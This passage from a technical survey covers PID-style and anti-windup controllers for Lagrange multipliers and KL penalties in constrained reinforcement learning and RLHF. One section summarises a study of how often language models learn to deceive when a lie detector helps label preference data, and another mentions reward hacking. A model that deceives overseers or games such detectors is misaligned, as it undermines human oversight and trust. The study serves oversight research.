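For an inequality such as C ≤ d, the two methods match less closely, and their runs differ because they cut their multipliers off at zero in different places. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the methods still have the same stable solutions when K_P = c, provided that each constraint either has a positive multiplier or is satisfied with strict inequality. Near such a solution, proportional-integral control converges at least as fast as the other method.

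The cut-off also affects the overshoot. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien use the incremental form and cut off the stored multiplier, while Stooke and colleagues cut off the integral and the final sum separately. In the constant-push model with K_P = 0.2, the incremental rule starts raising λ when x reaches 10, because the rise in x adds more to λ than the negative error subtracts. x then approaches the limit of 30 without passing it, but more slowly, coming within 1 of the limit only at about time 51. The same gains can give an overshoot of 3.7 or none, depending on how the program stores λ.

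Mathematicians already knew that a large enough c in the augmented Lagrangian makes every well-behaved local solution stable. Because of the equivalence, a large enough K_P does the same, as in the example from Cerone and colleagues, where the threshold is 1/4. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also prove that near a given solution, the oscillation disappears once K_P exceeds some finite threshold. But the threshold depends on the solution, which nobody knows before training.

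Setting K_P very high as a precaution causes other problems. In the constant-push model with K_P = 2, x stops rising almost as soon as it crosses the limit, but then takes about 200 units of time to remove most of the remaining error. With steps of one time unit, a K_P above about 2 makes x swing back and forth across the limit by growing amounts. Mathematicians call a problem with such different speeds *ill-conditioned*. The augmented Lagrangian has the same weakness, and its users have developed schedules that start with a low c and raise it only when the violations are not shrinking fast enough. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show on a small problem that such a schedule also works for K_P.

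The equivalence holds only if the policy takes one gradient step for each update of the multiplier. If it takes several, the squared penalty in the augmented Lagrangian changes at every step as the cost changes, while the controller's multiplier stays fixed until the next measurement. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian directly in that case.

This exception covers a lot of reinforcement learning. PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, and in the experiments of Stooke and colleagues it made eight passes over the data for each update of λ. Proportional control still worked well in those experiments, but the convergence proof does not apply to them.

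### Estimating the disturbance

A PID controller reacts to an error after it occurs. *Active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC), a method from industrial control, tries to estimate the cause of the error and cancel it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ADRC to multipliers. It treats everything that changes the cost, apart from the multiplier, as one unknown disturbance, including the effect of the reward, changes in the policy and sampling noise. An *observer*, a small calculation that runs alongside training, infers the disturbance from how the cost has changed, and the controller compensates for it.

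They also replace the fixed limit d with a moving setpoint r. It starts at the current cost and moves smoothly toward d, so the controller doesn't try to remove a large initial violation all at once.

The rule for λ has terms proportional to C − r, its rate of change and its accumulated sum, plus a small correction for the acceleration of r. With fixed gains, it is therefore a PID controller that follows a moving setpoint. The observer determines how the three gains relate to each other. The program can also raise the observer's gain during training when the cost becomes more erratic.

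Zhang and colleagues assume that the multiplier λ sets the *acceleration* of the cost. If so, a derivative term would add damping, as in textbook PID control. For plain gradient updates, their assumption contradicts the result of Cerone and colleagues, though it may be a fair approximation when the policy responds to λ with a long delay.

They compared the three controllers on simulated robots with four learning algorithms. The table gives the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded its limit.

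| Algorithm and task | Integral | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest figure in every row, but its margin over PID ranges from 2 to 30 points. The results also vary a lot between runs. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the standard deviations are 25 points for PID and 22 for ADRC, about as large as the difference between the two methods' figures. PID's advantage over integral control is small in several rows and disappears for DDPG on RacecarGoal.

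Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of the violations and 67% in the average cost. These figures match the best of three settings tested for one gain, again with PPO on RacecarGoal. The violation rate was 20% with that setting, 33% and 70% with the other two, and 79% with PID, so the method still needs tuning.

In an ablation on the same task, the full method had a violation rate of 33%, compared with 54% without the observer gain and 65% without the moving setpoint. This suggests that the moving setpoint contributes more to the improvement. It is also the easiest part to reuse, since a developer can add it to any controller without an observer or an assumption about the plant.

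ADRC still had an advantage over PID at the end of training on a swimming robot. With PPO, the final policies broke the limit 14% of the time under ADRC and 28% under PID, with nearly the same reward. With TRPO, the rates were 12% and 38%, and the reward was also higher under ADRC.

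## Anti-windup remedies applied to training penalties

Penalty weights have limits, as physical actuators do. A Lagrange multiplier λ cannot go below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the policy for raising the cost. Some programs also set a maximum for λ, or a minimum and a maximum for the KL coefficient β. When a weight reaches any of these limits, the stored sum of errors can continue past it.

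Engineers often have to estimate what their actuator delivered, but a training program computes the applied weight itself, so the exact excess needed for back-calculation is always available. A physical actuator cannot exceed its limit, and Hauswirth and colleagues, in their survey of optimisation and control, describe a saturating plant as a "constraint enforcer". In training, the limit is a line of code, and windup depends on whether that line clips the stored sum or only the copy that reaches the policy.

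### The cut-off at zero is already a clamp

The usual multiplier update is

λ(k+1) = max(0, λ(k) + K_I e(k))

where the error e is the cost minus its limit. Each update starts from the cut-off value, so this is the limited incremental form from process control. At λ = 0 the rule ignores negative errors and responds to the first positive error at once.

A small change to the program brings windup back:

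I(k+1) = I(k) + K_I e(k)

λ(k+1) = max(0, I(k+1))

The applied λ is still never negative, but the stored sum I can be. In the constant-push model, where K_I is 0.01, x climbs from zero at a rate of 1 toward its limit of 30. The error at time t is t − 30, so

I = 0.01 (t²/2 − 30t)

At time 30, when x reaches the limit, I is −4.5. The error then turns positive, but I needs another 30 units of time to get back to zero, and x climbs to 60 with no penalty at all. When λ finally starts to rise, x is 30 above the limit and still moving at full speed. The overshoot is

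√(30² + 10²) ≈ 31.6

With the clamp, the overshoot is 10. Without it, the windup gets worse the longer the policy stays below the limit. If the policy spends 100 units of time at zero cost before the cost starts to climb, I is −34.5 when the cost reaches the limit, and the overshoot is nearly 84. The clamp keeps the overshoot at 10 in this case too.

The PID algorithm of Stooke and colleagues clips both the stored integral and the final λ at zero. Clipping the integral prevents windup. The final λ must still be clipped because a negative proportional term can make it negative even when the integral is positive.

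A clamp at zero has no effect on rules that change λ by a percentage, because their λ never reaches zero. In the earlier *Safe RLHF* example, λ took about 900 steps to recover from 0.1 to 1. With a floor of 0.5, recovery would take about 100 steps. But the floor would keep some penalty on the policy even when it is safe without one.

### Strong anti-windup approximates projection

Back-calculation comes between the clamp and no protection. In continuous time, it changes the stored sum by

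dI/dt = K_I e + K_T (λ − I), where λ = max(0, I)

The table shows what happens in the constant-push model as the tracking gain K_T increases.

| K_T | Stored sum when x reaches 30 | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no protection) | −4.5 | 31.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 13.6 |
| 1 | −0.01 | 10.05 |
| Clamp at zero | 0 | 10 |

Hauswirth, Dörfler and Teel (2020), in *Anti-Windup Approximations of Oblique Projected Dynamics for Feedback-Based Optimization*, prove that this pattern is general. They study an integral controller whose output must stay in an allowed set, with an anti-windup term of gain K_T that pulls the stored value back toward the nearest allowed point. In the simplest version, the stored value never strays more than M/K_T from the set, where M is the controller's highest speed. As K_T goes to infinity, the controller's path over any finite period converges to that of a *projected* system,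 which moves freely inside the set and, at the edge, drops the part of its motion that points outward.

If an integral controller follows the downhill slope of an objective, its behaviour approaches projected gradient flow, a standard method for constrained optimisation, as the anti-windup gain increases. An engineer can therefore approximate this method by adding strong anti-windup to the controller, even without knowing the actuator's limits in advance. This is also why mathematicians and control engineers arrived at the same line of code for λ, which mathematicians see as a projection onto the allowed values and control engineers see as anti-windup with a very high gain.

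The theorem requires that every point close to the allowed set have a single nearest point in the set. Convex sets qualify, including the values λ ≥ 0, but Hauswirth and his co-authors give a counterexample in which the set has a sharp inward notch. The objective does not have to be convex, so the result covers more of machine learning than most convergence theorems do. It assumes continuous time and exact measurements, and it shows only that the two systems behave alike, which does not guarantee that they settle. For example, the clamped constant-push model and its back-calculation version both swing forever.

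Convergence to the optimum has been proved even at finite K_T for a class of problems that resembles strongly convex optimisation. Standard multiplier updates fall outside this class because the objective has no curvature in λ to pull λ back.

Casti and Zampieri (2025), in *Anti-windup design for internal model online constrained optimization*, add anti-windup to a projection-based algorithm that tracks a moving optimum using a built-in model of how the optimum moves. That model has a memory, as an integral term does, so it can wind up when the projection blocks its output. They tested the correction on a quadratic problem with ten nonnegative variables. It reduced the tracking error, most clearly when variables reached zero or left it. But the evidence consists of two simulations, and Casti and Zampieri leave the extension to multiplier methods for future work.

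### Saddle-point PID

A clamp on the integral alone leaves open how to treat the proportional term. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, propose a controller for inequality constraints that handles both terms together. In the notation used here, it is

v = I + K_P e

λ = max(0, v)

dI/dt = k (λ − I)

The first line adds the proportional term to the stored value, and the second removes negative results. The third makes I a moving average of the penalty weights that the policy actually received, and k sets how quickly old values fade.

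When v is positive, λ − I equals K_P e, so I changes at the rate k K_P e, which is ordinary integral action with K_I = k K_P. When v is negative, λ is zero and I decays toward zero at the rate k, however far the cost is below its limit. If I starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, because at I = 0 its rate of change is k λ, which is at least zero.

The controller is back-calculation with gain K_T = k = K_I/K_P, the only gain for which substituting v into the back-calculation formula gives the third line. This is the common choice T_t = T_i in process control.

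The resting points are also correct. I stops changing only when it equals λ. If λ is then positive, the proportional term must be zero, so the cost is at its limit. If λ is zero, the cost must be at or below the limit. An unclamped integrator has no resting point when the policy is below the limit, because its stored sum keeps falling.

In the constant-push model with K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 0.01, x first approaches the limit just as it does under the PID algorithm of Stooke and colleagues, and overshoots it by 3.7. The two rules differ after a temporary drop in cost. Suppose x has settled at 30, with λ and I both at 1, and a batch of easier prompts then lowers x by 10. The penalty disappears and x climbs back toward the limit.

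| Treatment of the stored value | Integral term when λ becomes positive again | Overshoot after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average of λ (saddle-point PID) | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| Clamp on the integral alone | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 3.7 |

The saddle-point controller does best here because it retains more of the old penalty. If the constraint had become permanently easier, this would be a disadvantage because λ would fall to its new value more slowly.

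### What the convergence proofs cover

Centorrino and colleagues prove that the method converges to a solution from any starting point, for any positive gains, if the objective (written as a minimisation) and the inequality constraints are convex, any equality constraints are linear, and some point strictly satisfies every inequality. If the objective is also strongly convex and smooth, and the constraints are linear and independent, convergence is exponential.

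The proof uses a quantity similar to energy:

V = |x − x*|²/2 + |I − I*|²/(2 k K_P)

where x* and I* are values at a solution. For a convex problem with only inequality constraints, V falls at least as fast as |λ − I|²/K_P. When the controller is not saturated, this expression equals K_P e², so the proportional term removes energy whenever the cost is away from its limit. When the controller is saturated, the decay of I removes energy instead.

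This argument depends on convexity, which guarantees that the slope of the objective never pushes x away from the solution strongly enough to raise V. The objective may not be convex when training a neural network. In RLHF, the average reward and cost are linear in the probabilities of the answers, and the KL penalty is convex in them, so the problem would be convex if training adjusted those probabilities directly. But training adjusts the network's parameters, and the probabilities depend on them nonlinearly.

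For nonconvex problems, Centorrino and colleagues prove local stability with equality constraints if K_P is large enough. In their nonconvex example with an inequality, the inequality is not active at the solution. They leave discrete updates and a general analysis of nonconvex problems for future work. Their experiments cover a four-variable benchmark, a pricing game and the control of an inverted pendulum. None of them involves training a network or the noise of sampled answers.

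The inequality controller also has no derivative term. If it had one, λ would depend on the cost's current rate of change, which itself depends on λ through the cut-off. Solving this circular relation remains an open problem. Stooke and colleagues avoid the circularity by using the change in cost since earlier measurements, but the proofs do not cover that version.

Even in the convex case, the proven convergence rate goes to zero as the proportional gain K_P grows, because a high gain keeps pushing the controller into saturation. In a pricing game with ten periods, higher gains at first sped up convergence, but raising the proportional gain for the inequality constraints from 45 to 60 hindered it.

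### Dual restarts

A more drastic remedy sets λ to zero as soon as the cost falls below its limit. Sohrabi and colleagues call this a *dual restart* and credit it to earlier work on sparse networks by Gallego-Posada and colleagues. In game theory it is a best response, because λ = 0 maximizes the Lagrangian when the constraint is strictly satisfied.

Restarts prevent the policy from complying far more than necessary. In the ResNet-18 sparsity experiment, where gradient ascent on λ overshot badly, restarts left the layers between 0 and 1.2 points above the limit. Training accuracy was 95.0% and test accuracy 85.3%, both slightly lower than with νPI.

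The constant-push model may explain why the layers ended above the limit. Under integral control with restarts, x rises to 40 and falls back to 30 as before. As x passes below 30, λ drops from 2 to zero and the reward immediately pushes x up again. Restarts remove the over-enforcement that drove x below the limit, but they add no damping, so the swings above the limit remain and x averages 36.4 instead of 30.

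Restarts require a reliable test of whether the constraint is strictly satisfied. Many solutions lie exactly at the limit, where λ must stay positive to balance the reward. A rounding error or noisy measurement can make such a constraint look strictly satisfied, and a restart then discards a correct multiplier. If the noise is symmetric and the policy is exactly at its limit, half of all measurements trigger a false restart. Sohrabi and colleagues observed poor dynamics with restarts on the iris classification problem, where the constraints are exactly active for the flowers that determine the decision boundary.

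Sparsity is a favourable case because a program can compute the expected number of remaining parameters without sampling. A program has to estimate the average cost of a language model's answers from a batch, so restarts would need at least a safety margin below the limit. A margin would not help if the policy satisfies the constraint only temporarily.

### A weighted average of past errors

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* replaces the sum of errors with a weighted average, to keep the integral term from growing very large:

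I(k+1) = I(k) + w (e(k) − I(k)), with w between 0 and 1

This is a leaky integral, so it brings back a steady-state error, and the policy comes to rest above its limit.

In the constant-push model, suppose w = 0.01, K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 1, so that the integral term initially builds up at the usual rate of 0.01 times the error. At rest, λ = (K_P + K_I) e must equal 1, so the error is 0.83. If the reward pushed five times as hard, the error would be 4.2. The saddle-point controller averages the applied λ instead of the error, so its I can rest at any positive value with the error at zero.

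The weighted average suits problems where the limit is often unattainable and a small permanent violation is acceptable. Its experimental support comes from one task, in which a simulated car had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25. Ordinary PID control often violated the limit and gave erratic rewards. Proportional control alone earned poor rewards, which the paper attributes to steady-state error. The weighted average met the limit and earned good rewards.

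The paper's pseudocode differs from the equation above by adding only the positive part of e − I, so the stored average can rise but never fall. A policy that starts far above its limit then makes a permanent contribution to λ, which only a negative proportional term can offset. The equation is the better version to implement because it lets the average fall.

### Ceilings and rescaling

When no policy can satisfy the constraint, λ keeps growing, and the clamp at zero only limits it from below. A ceiling stops the growth but, like the clamp, has to act on the stored value.

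In the earlier constant-push example, x cannot fall below 32 until the policy learns to comply. The table shows how far x then falls below the limit of 30 under pure integral control. Where a ceiling applies, it is 2.

| Rule | Drop below the limit after 125 units of waiting | After 450 units |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 25.1 | 90.0 |
| Ceiling on the applied copy only | 20.1 | 41.3 |
| Ceiling on the stored λ | 10.2 | 10.2 |
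| Division of the update by 1 + λ | 13.4 | 33.5 |
| Division by 1 + λ and a ceiling on the stored λ | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If the stored value λ has a ceiling, the length of the wait no longer matters once λ reaches it. The ceiling must be higher than the multiplier that balances the reward. In the constant-push model, a ceiling of 0.8 would be too low, and x would rise by 0.2 per unit of time for as long as training lasted. While λ is at its ceiling, it acts as a fixed penalty weight, and the constraint is no longer guaranteed.

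The right ceiling is hard to know in advance because the balancing multiplier depends on the scale of the reward. If λ stays at its ceiling, the limit may be unattainable or the ceiling too low. Projects that cap λ provide little evidence that the cap itself helps. In *LACONIC*, for example, Liu and colleagues combined the cap with a new length penalty, so the reduction in tokens does not measure the effect of the cap alone.

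In the model, dividing the update by 1 + λ keeps x from falling at a speed greater than 1 and roughly halves the drop after 125 units of waiting. Stooke and colleagues also used the division in their integral-only baselines, so their comparisons do not measure its effect.

The stored λ still winds up, so a longer wait increases the drop in the table from 13.4 to 33.5. Rescaling works well on its own if violations are short, but it also needs a ceiling if the limit is unattainable.

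Stooke and colleagues mention a variation that could combine the two. A controller could directly adjust the cost's share of the update, u = λ/(1 + λ), and limit the stored value to between 0 and 1, so that no hidden excess could build up in either direction. They left testing this for future work.

### Remedies and their counterparts in training

| Engineering remedy | Training counterpart | Evidence | How it fails |
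|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental form with limited output | λ cut off at zero, with the cut-off value stored | Overshoot of 10 instead of 31.6 in the constant-push model; theory from Hauswirth and colleagues | Windup returns if only the applied copy is cut off; no effect on rules that change λ by a percentage |
| Back-calculation | Saddle-point PID | Convergence proofs for convex problems by Centorrino and colleagues | No general proof for neural networks; a very high K_P slows or prevents convergence |
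| Reset of the integral term | Dual restarts | Layers within 1.2 points of the sparsity limit in tests by Sohrabi and colleagues | False resets when measurements are noisy or constraints exactly active |
| Leaky integral | Weighted average of past errors | One simulated driving task in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* | Permanent violation that grows with the strength of the reward |
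| Upper limit on the stored control signal | Ceiling on λ | Drop of 10.2 instead of 90.0 in the constant-push model after a long wait | Permanent violation if the ceiling is too low |
| Bounded effect of the actuator | Division of the update by 1 + λ | Used by Stooke and colleagues in all their experiments, without a separate test | Stored λ keeps growing while the limit is out of reach |
| Slower setpoint changes | Cost limit that moves gradually toward its final value | Ablation of the ADRC controller on one robot task | Permits violations until the moving limit reaches its final value |

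## PID controllers on the KL penalty, fixed penalties and no penalty

Most of the evidence for proportional and derivative terms in training comes from simulated robots. In 2026, several projects used them to control a language model's KL penalty. These controllers can hold the KL divergence near a target in models of very different sizes, but the evidence that this improves the models' answers is weak. Most developers use a small fixed β or no KL penalty at all.

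### Equal drift at every model size

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, study how often language models learn to deceive when a lie detector helps label the comparisons for the reward model. They trained five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six smaller Qwen models. With a fixed β, models of different sizes drift by different amounts, and the rate of deception depends partly on the drift. They therefore gave every run the same KL target, 0.15, and used a controller to set β.

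The controller follows the design of Stooke and colleagues. With e as the measured KL minus 0.15, it sets

β = 5 e + 0.01 × (sum of all errors so far) + 50 × (smoothed change in KL), but never below 0.05

The smoothed change is 99% of its previous value plus 1% of the latest change, and the controller uses it only when it is positive. β is 0.05 for the first batch because there is no history yet.

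The proportional term does most of the work. Under a constant error, the integral term would need 500 updates to match it, and a run lasts only about 430 (half a pass through 55,065 prompts, 64 per update). The derivative gain of 50 looks large, but the smoothing passes on just 1% of each change. Adding up the pieces gives

derivative term = 0.5 × (current KL − moving average of earlier KL)

where the average covers roughly the last 100 updates. This is a proportional term with a tenth of the main gain.

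A controller like this leaves a small steady-state error for most of the run. If it takes a β of 0.2 to hold the policy, the proportional term alone produces that β when the KL is 0.19. The integral term removes the error with a time constant of 500 updates, so the KL would still be about 0.167 at the end of the run.

Hollinsworth and colleagues smooth the changes in measured KL before discarding the negative ones, so the upward and downward noise largely cancels. If the controller discarded negative changes first, only the upward jumps would remain. With a constant KL and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each measurement, those jumps would permanently add about 0.28 to β, which is more than the β that most of the runs needed.

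The floor of 0.05 keeps β from collapsing at the start of training, as it can under the rule of Ziegler and colleagues. Protecting the stored sum from windup also makes little difference here. Without protection, 100 updates at zero KL would leave the sum at −15, which lowers β by 0.15. A KL only 0.03 above the target would cancel that reduction.

Hollinsworth and colleagues list the values of β that the controller set for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The five runs differ in how many of the lies the detector catches.

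| Lies caught by the detector | Mean β | Median β | Lowest β | Highest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 7.76 |
| 69.5% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 79.8% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 90.3% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 98.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

They report stable tracking "without oscillation or overshoot", and illustrate it with a run of the 70-billion-parameter model. The highest β in the first row, 7.76, does not fit that description. With these gains, β can reach that value only if the measured KL jumps to roughly 1.6, more than ten times its target. The median of 0.13 suggests that the jump was brief. In the other four runs, β never rose above 0.47, so the measured KL was at most about 0.24. Some of the excess over the target may be noise in single batches.

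### Controllers that change β by a percentage

*Pixelis* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to examine images and videos with tools such as zooming and text recognition. It also has a KL target of 0.15, with a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20. The KL is an average per token, so a 50-token answer at the target has drifted 7.5 nats in total. The update is

β(t+1) = β(t) × (1 + 0.30 e(t) + 0.05 I(t) + 0.10 (e(t) − e(t−1)))

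where e is measurement minus setpoint and I is the sum of errors, clipped to between −5 and 5. β itself stays between 0.001 and 100. The program smooths the KL before computing the error, with 90% of the weight on the old value, and leaves the derivative term off for the first 100 updates to avoid a sudden jump in β. When moving to another base model, it also divides the error by the target.

As with the rule of Ziegler and colleagues, the names of the gains are misleading, because log β accumulates the terms in the brackets. The "proportional" gain of 0.30 gives integral control, and the "derivative" gain of 0.10 gives proportional control. The "integral" gain of 0.05 gives a sum of sums, which ordinary PID control doesn't have.

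That double sum can destabilise the loop. In the bell-curve model from the discussion of the adaptive KL penalty, a 1% rise in β lowers the KL by about 2%. If the policy responds immediately and errors are measured relative to the target, the gains and smoothing of *Pixelis* make small oscillations in this model grow by about a quarter per cycle until the limit on I takes effect. Setting the gain of 0.05 to zero makes them shrink instead, with each cycle about a fifth as large as the one before.

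*Pixelis* reports an overshoot below 10% in its own checks, so its real policy must behave differently from the model. But the model's result is still a reason not to copy the gains. For models of other sizes, *Pixelis* recommends retuning them, starting with the 0.30, then the 0.10, and finally the 0.05.

The clip on I limits windup reasonably well. At its upper limit of 5, I raises β by 25% per update. If the KL then falls to half its target, I drops to 3 in four updates, and β stops rising.

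Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, uses a simpler rule in a method called DualLoop-DPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Its β has a similar role to the KL coefficient, since it sets how far the fully trained policy should move from the reference model. The *slow loop* of DualLoop-DPO is

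β_base(t+1) = β_base(t) exp(0.01 e(t))

with e as the smoothed KL minus a target of 0.04, divided by the target. This is pure integral control of log β, like the rule in *PowerGenie*. Chai adds a deadband, which leaves β_base alone while the KL is within 10% of the target, and keeps β_base between 0.05 and 2.

The slow loop may push in the wrong direction during a short run. In DPO, the size of an update is proportional to

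β / (1 + exp(βM))

where M measures how much more strongly the policy favours the chosen answer than the reference model does. At the start M is zero, so doubling β doubles the update. Chai warns that a high β therefore causes excessive drift, yet the slow loop raises β when the drift is too large. A higher β does pull the policy closer to the reference model once training has converged, but Chai's runs last only 120 updates. If β still mainly sets the size of the updates at that stage, more drift leads to a higher β and then to still more drift.

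### Controllers that respond to reward or uncertainty

DualLoop-DPO also has a *fast loop*, which multiplies β_base by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch. At H = 1, β is five times its base value. This is meant to make the model learn more from comparisons it is undecided about. Despite its name, the fast loop is feedforward control, because it computes β directly from the batch without comparing any result with a target.

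Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, uses PID control to set the permitted KL instead of β. The penalty is zero while the smoothed KL is below a threshold τ, and above it the penalty grows with the square of the excess. The threshold is

τ = (base value + PID output) × phase factor, kept between 0.1 and 0.6

The error is the latest rise in the smoothed reward minus 0.001. If the reward rises faster than 0.001 per step, the threshold loosens and lets the policy drift further. If progress slows, the threshold tightens. The phase factor ranges from 0.8 when the reward has levelled off to 1.5 during the first 50 steps. SAFE also strengthens the penalty when the policy's choice of words becomes too predictable, and it uses a soft minimum of two value estimates, which favours the lower one.

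The controller's setpoint, a rise in reward of 0.001 per step, can't be sustained. Over Maity's 2,000 steps it would raise the reward by 2, but the highest reward in the experiment was 0.748. The sum of errors equals the total rise in smoothed reward minus 0.001 times the number of steps, so it becomes increasingly negative once the reward levels off. A clamp at −1 and 1 stops this windup, but the integral term still mostly acts as a slow timer that tightens the KL threshold late in training, whether or not the policy has drifted.

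### What the comparisons isolate

None of these projects tests the integral or derivative term of its controller separately. They also measure success in different ways, from benchmark accuracy to the same reward that training maximised.

The cleanest comparison between a PID controller and a fixed β comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who repeated their main Llama experiments with β fixed. The controller had made realised KL comparable across model sizes. With a fixed β, it varied with model size, but the rates of undetected deception stayed very close to those under PID control. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were deceptive, so this measure is separate from the reward model's score.

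*Pixelis* compares training with and without KL control while the model continues to learn from unlabelled questions. In this phase, it measures the KL from a slowly moving average of the policy. With all its safeguards, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5% over 8,000 updates and the KL stayed near its target, with a median of 0.16. Without KL control, the KL passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. The accuracy gain is real, and the collapse shows that this kind of training needs some restraint, but a suitable fixed β might have worked as well. *Pixelis* also claims that its controller settles faster and overshoots less than purely proportional control, but a comparison with no control cannot test this.

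Another result in *Pixelis* casts doubt on the controller. The method normally chooses the answer to learn from by a weighted vote that can abstain. With a simple majority vote and the same KL range, the median KL was 0.22, nearly 50% above the target. Integral action should remove an error that lasts through most of a run.

Maity trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each of two methods, SAFE and PPO. Over the whole of training, the average reward was 0.725 for SAFE and 0.689 for PPO. By the last 50 steps the rewards were almost the same, 0.729 for SAFE and 0.726 for PPO, and both methods peaked at 0.748. Most of SAFE's gain in average reward therefore comes from reaching a good reward sooner and avoiding drops. PPO had two drops of more than 20% and SAFE had none.

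All these figures are scores from the reward model that training maximised, so they do not show whether people would prefer the answers. Maity presents resistance to reward hacking only as a hypothesis. The p-value for the difference in reward is below 10^−75, but the test assumes that successive steps of a run are independent measurements, so it gives little evidence about whether a second run would produce the same result.

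Maity also tested an intermediate version with two value estimates and a one-sided KL penalty, but without the PID threshold, the phase factor or the adjustment for predictability. Its average reward was 0.672, lower than PPO's. Adding those parts made up the difference, but Maity added them all at once and acknowledges that their separate contributions are unclear.

Only Chai removes the limits on β and the smoothing one at a time. Two AI judges preferred DualLoop-DPO over both a fixed β and a gradually changing one in about 86% of comparisons. Removing the smoothing lowered the win rate to 78%, and removing either the fast loop or the limits on β lowered it to about 80%. Removing the deadband made almost no difference. Chai does not report a version without the slow loop, which controls the KL.

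The effect of the smoothing is suspiciously large. The slow loop already averages out noise, because each error changes β_base by only 1% of its value. If the KL ends near its target, removing the smoothing changes the final β_base by only about 9%, apart from the effect of the deadband. Such a small change seems unlikely to cause an eight-point drop. Chai trained on about 300 comparisons with a single random seed, so differences between runs may explain much of the drop.

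The results are also uncertain because they depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini preferred DualLoop-DPO to two other methods that vary β during training 91% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred it only 64% of the time. On a set of safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO beat the untrained base model in only 30.5% of comparisons, although it did better than the versions with a fixed or gradually changing β.

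### Delay

A controller always acts on slightly old information. Hollinsworth and colleagues generate answers while the model is training, so each update uses answers from the policy one update earlier. Smoothing adds a longer lag. With 90% of the weight on the previous smoothed value, the measurements are on average 9 updates old, and with 99% they are 99 updates old.

In the constant-push model, a proportional-integral controller's swings start to grow if the delay is too long. The table gives the longest delay before this happens, with K_I = 0.01.

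| K_P | Longest delay, in units of time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 |

Without a proportional term, any delay makes the swings grow. A moderate proportional gain damps them, but a high one makes the controller overreact to old measurements. Raising K_P until the overshoot disappears worked in Sohrabi and colleagues' sparsity task, but it is riskier in a loop with long delays. A delay of one update hardly matters if the loop takes tens of updates to respond, but the delay from a long moving average can matter a great deal.

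### Noise and biased measurements

The KL estimate comes from a sample of answers, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Hollinsworth and colleagues use 512 answers per update and Maity uses 16, so for answers of similar variability Maity's estimates are nearly six times as noisy. Over short stretches of the SAFE run, the KL estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.3, partly because the KL itself was changing. If a controller with K_P = 5 acted on these estimates directly, β would swing by about 1.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues apply their proportional term to the unsmoothed KL, which works only because their batches are large.

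The estimate can even be negative, although a true KL divergence cannot. Maity describes a run with a standard KL controller in which this preceded a collapse:

| Step | Estimated KL | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| 1,450 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 1,500 | 1.36 | 0.59 |
| 1,550 | 2.89 | 0.41 |

According to Maity, the controller relaxes the penalty when the KL estimate is negative. Under the rule of Ziegler and colleagues, 50 updates with negative estimates would lower β by 64%. This is a plausible mechanism for the collapse, but the table does not prove it because it omits β.

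In one of Maity's comparisons, the mean KL over all 2,000 steps was −0.053 for SAFE and −0.241 for the intermediate version. True KL is never negative, and random errors should largely cancel over that many steps, so the estimator was probably biased. This can happen, for example, if a program generates answers at one sampling temperature and computes their probabilities at another.

Integral control makes a biased KL estimate easy to overlook because it brings the *measured* KL to the target. If the estimate is 0.2 too low and the target is 0.15, the true KL settles at 0.35 while the training log shows 0.15.

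### Changing gain

The effect of a given change in β depends on the reward model and on how far the policy has moved. In the bell-curve model, KL = 1/(2β²), so a small change in β changes KL about 390 times as much at a KL of 8 as at 0.15. A controller that adds a fixed amount to β cannot be well tuned at both points. In this model, a given percentage change in β always produces the same percentage change in KL, which favours adjusting log β.

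Hollinsworth and colleagues' controller is also as sensitive to reward scale as Stooke and colleagues' controller. If scores were ten times as large, a run that needed β = 0.2 would need β = 2. The proportional term would reach that value only at a KL of 0.55, and the integral term is too slow to correct the error within a run.

The gain can also differ between reward models. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' fixed-β experiments, policies drifted further when the lie detector missed more lies, because each unit of drift then increased the reward more.

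### Fixed β and β = 0

A fixed β has one setting to choose, no stored sum to wind up and no feedback delay. The policy may end at an unexpected KL, but a developer who trains one model at a time can check the result and adjust β for the next run. Lambert notes that the training library TRL has deleted its adaptive KL controller, and that another library, open-instruct, applies a constant β of 0.05 directly in the loss.

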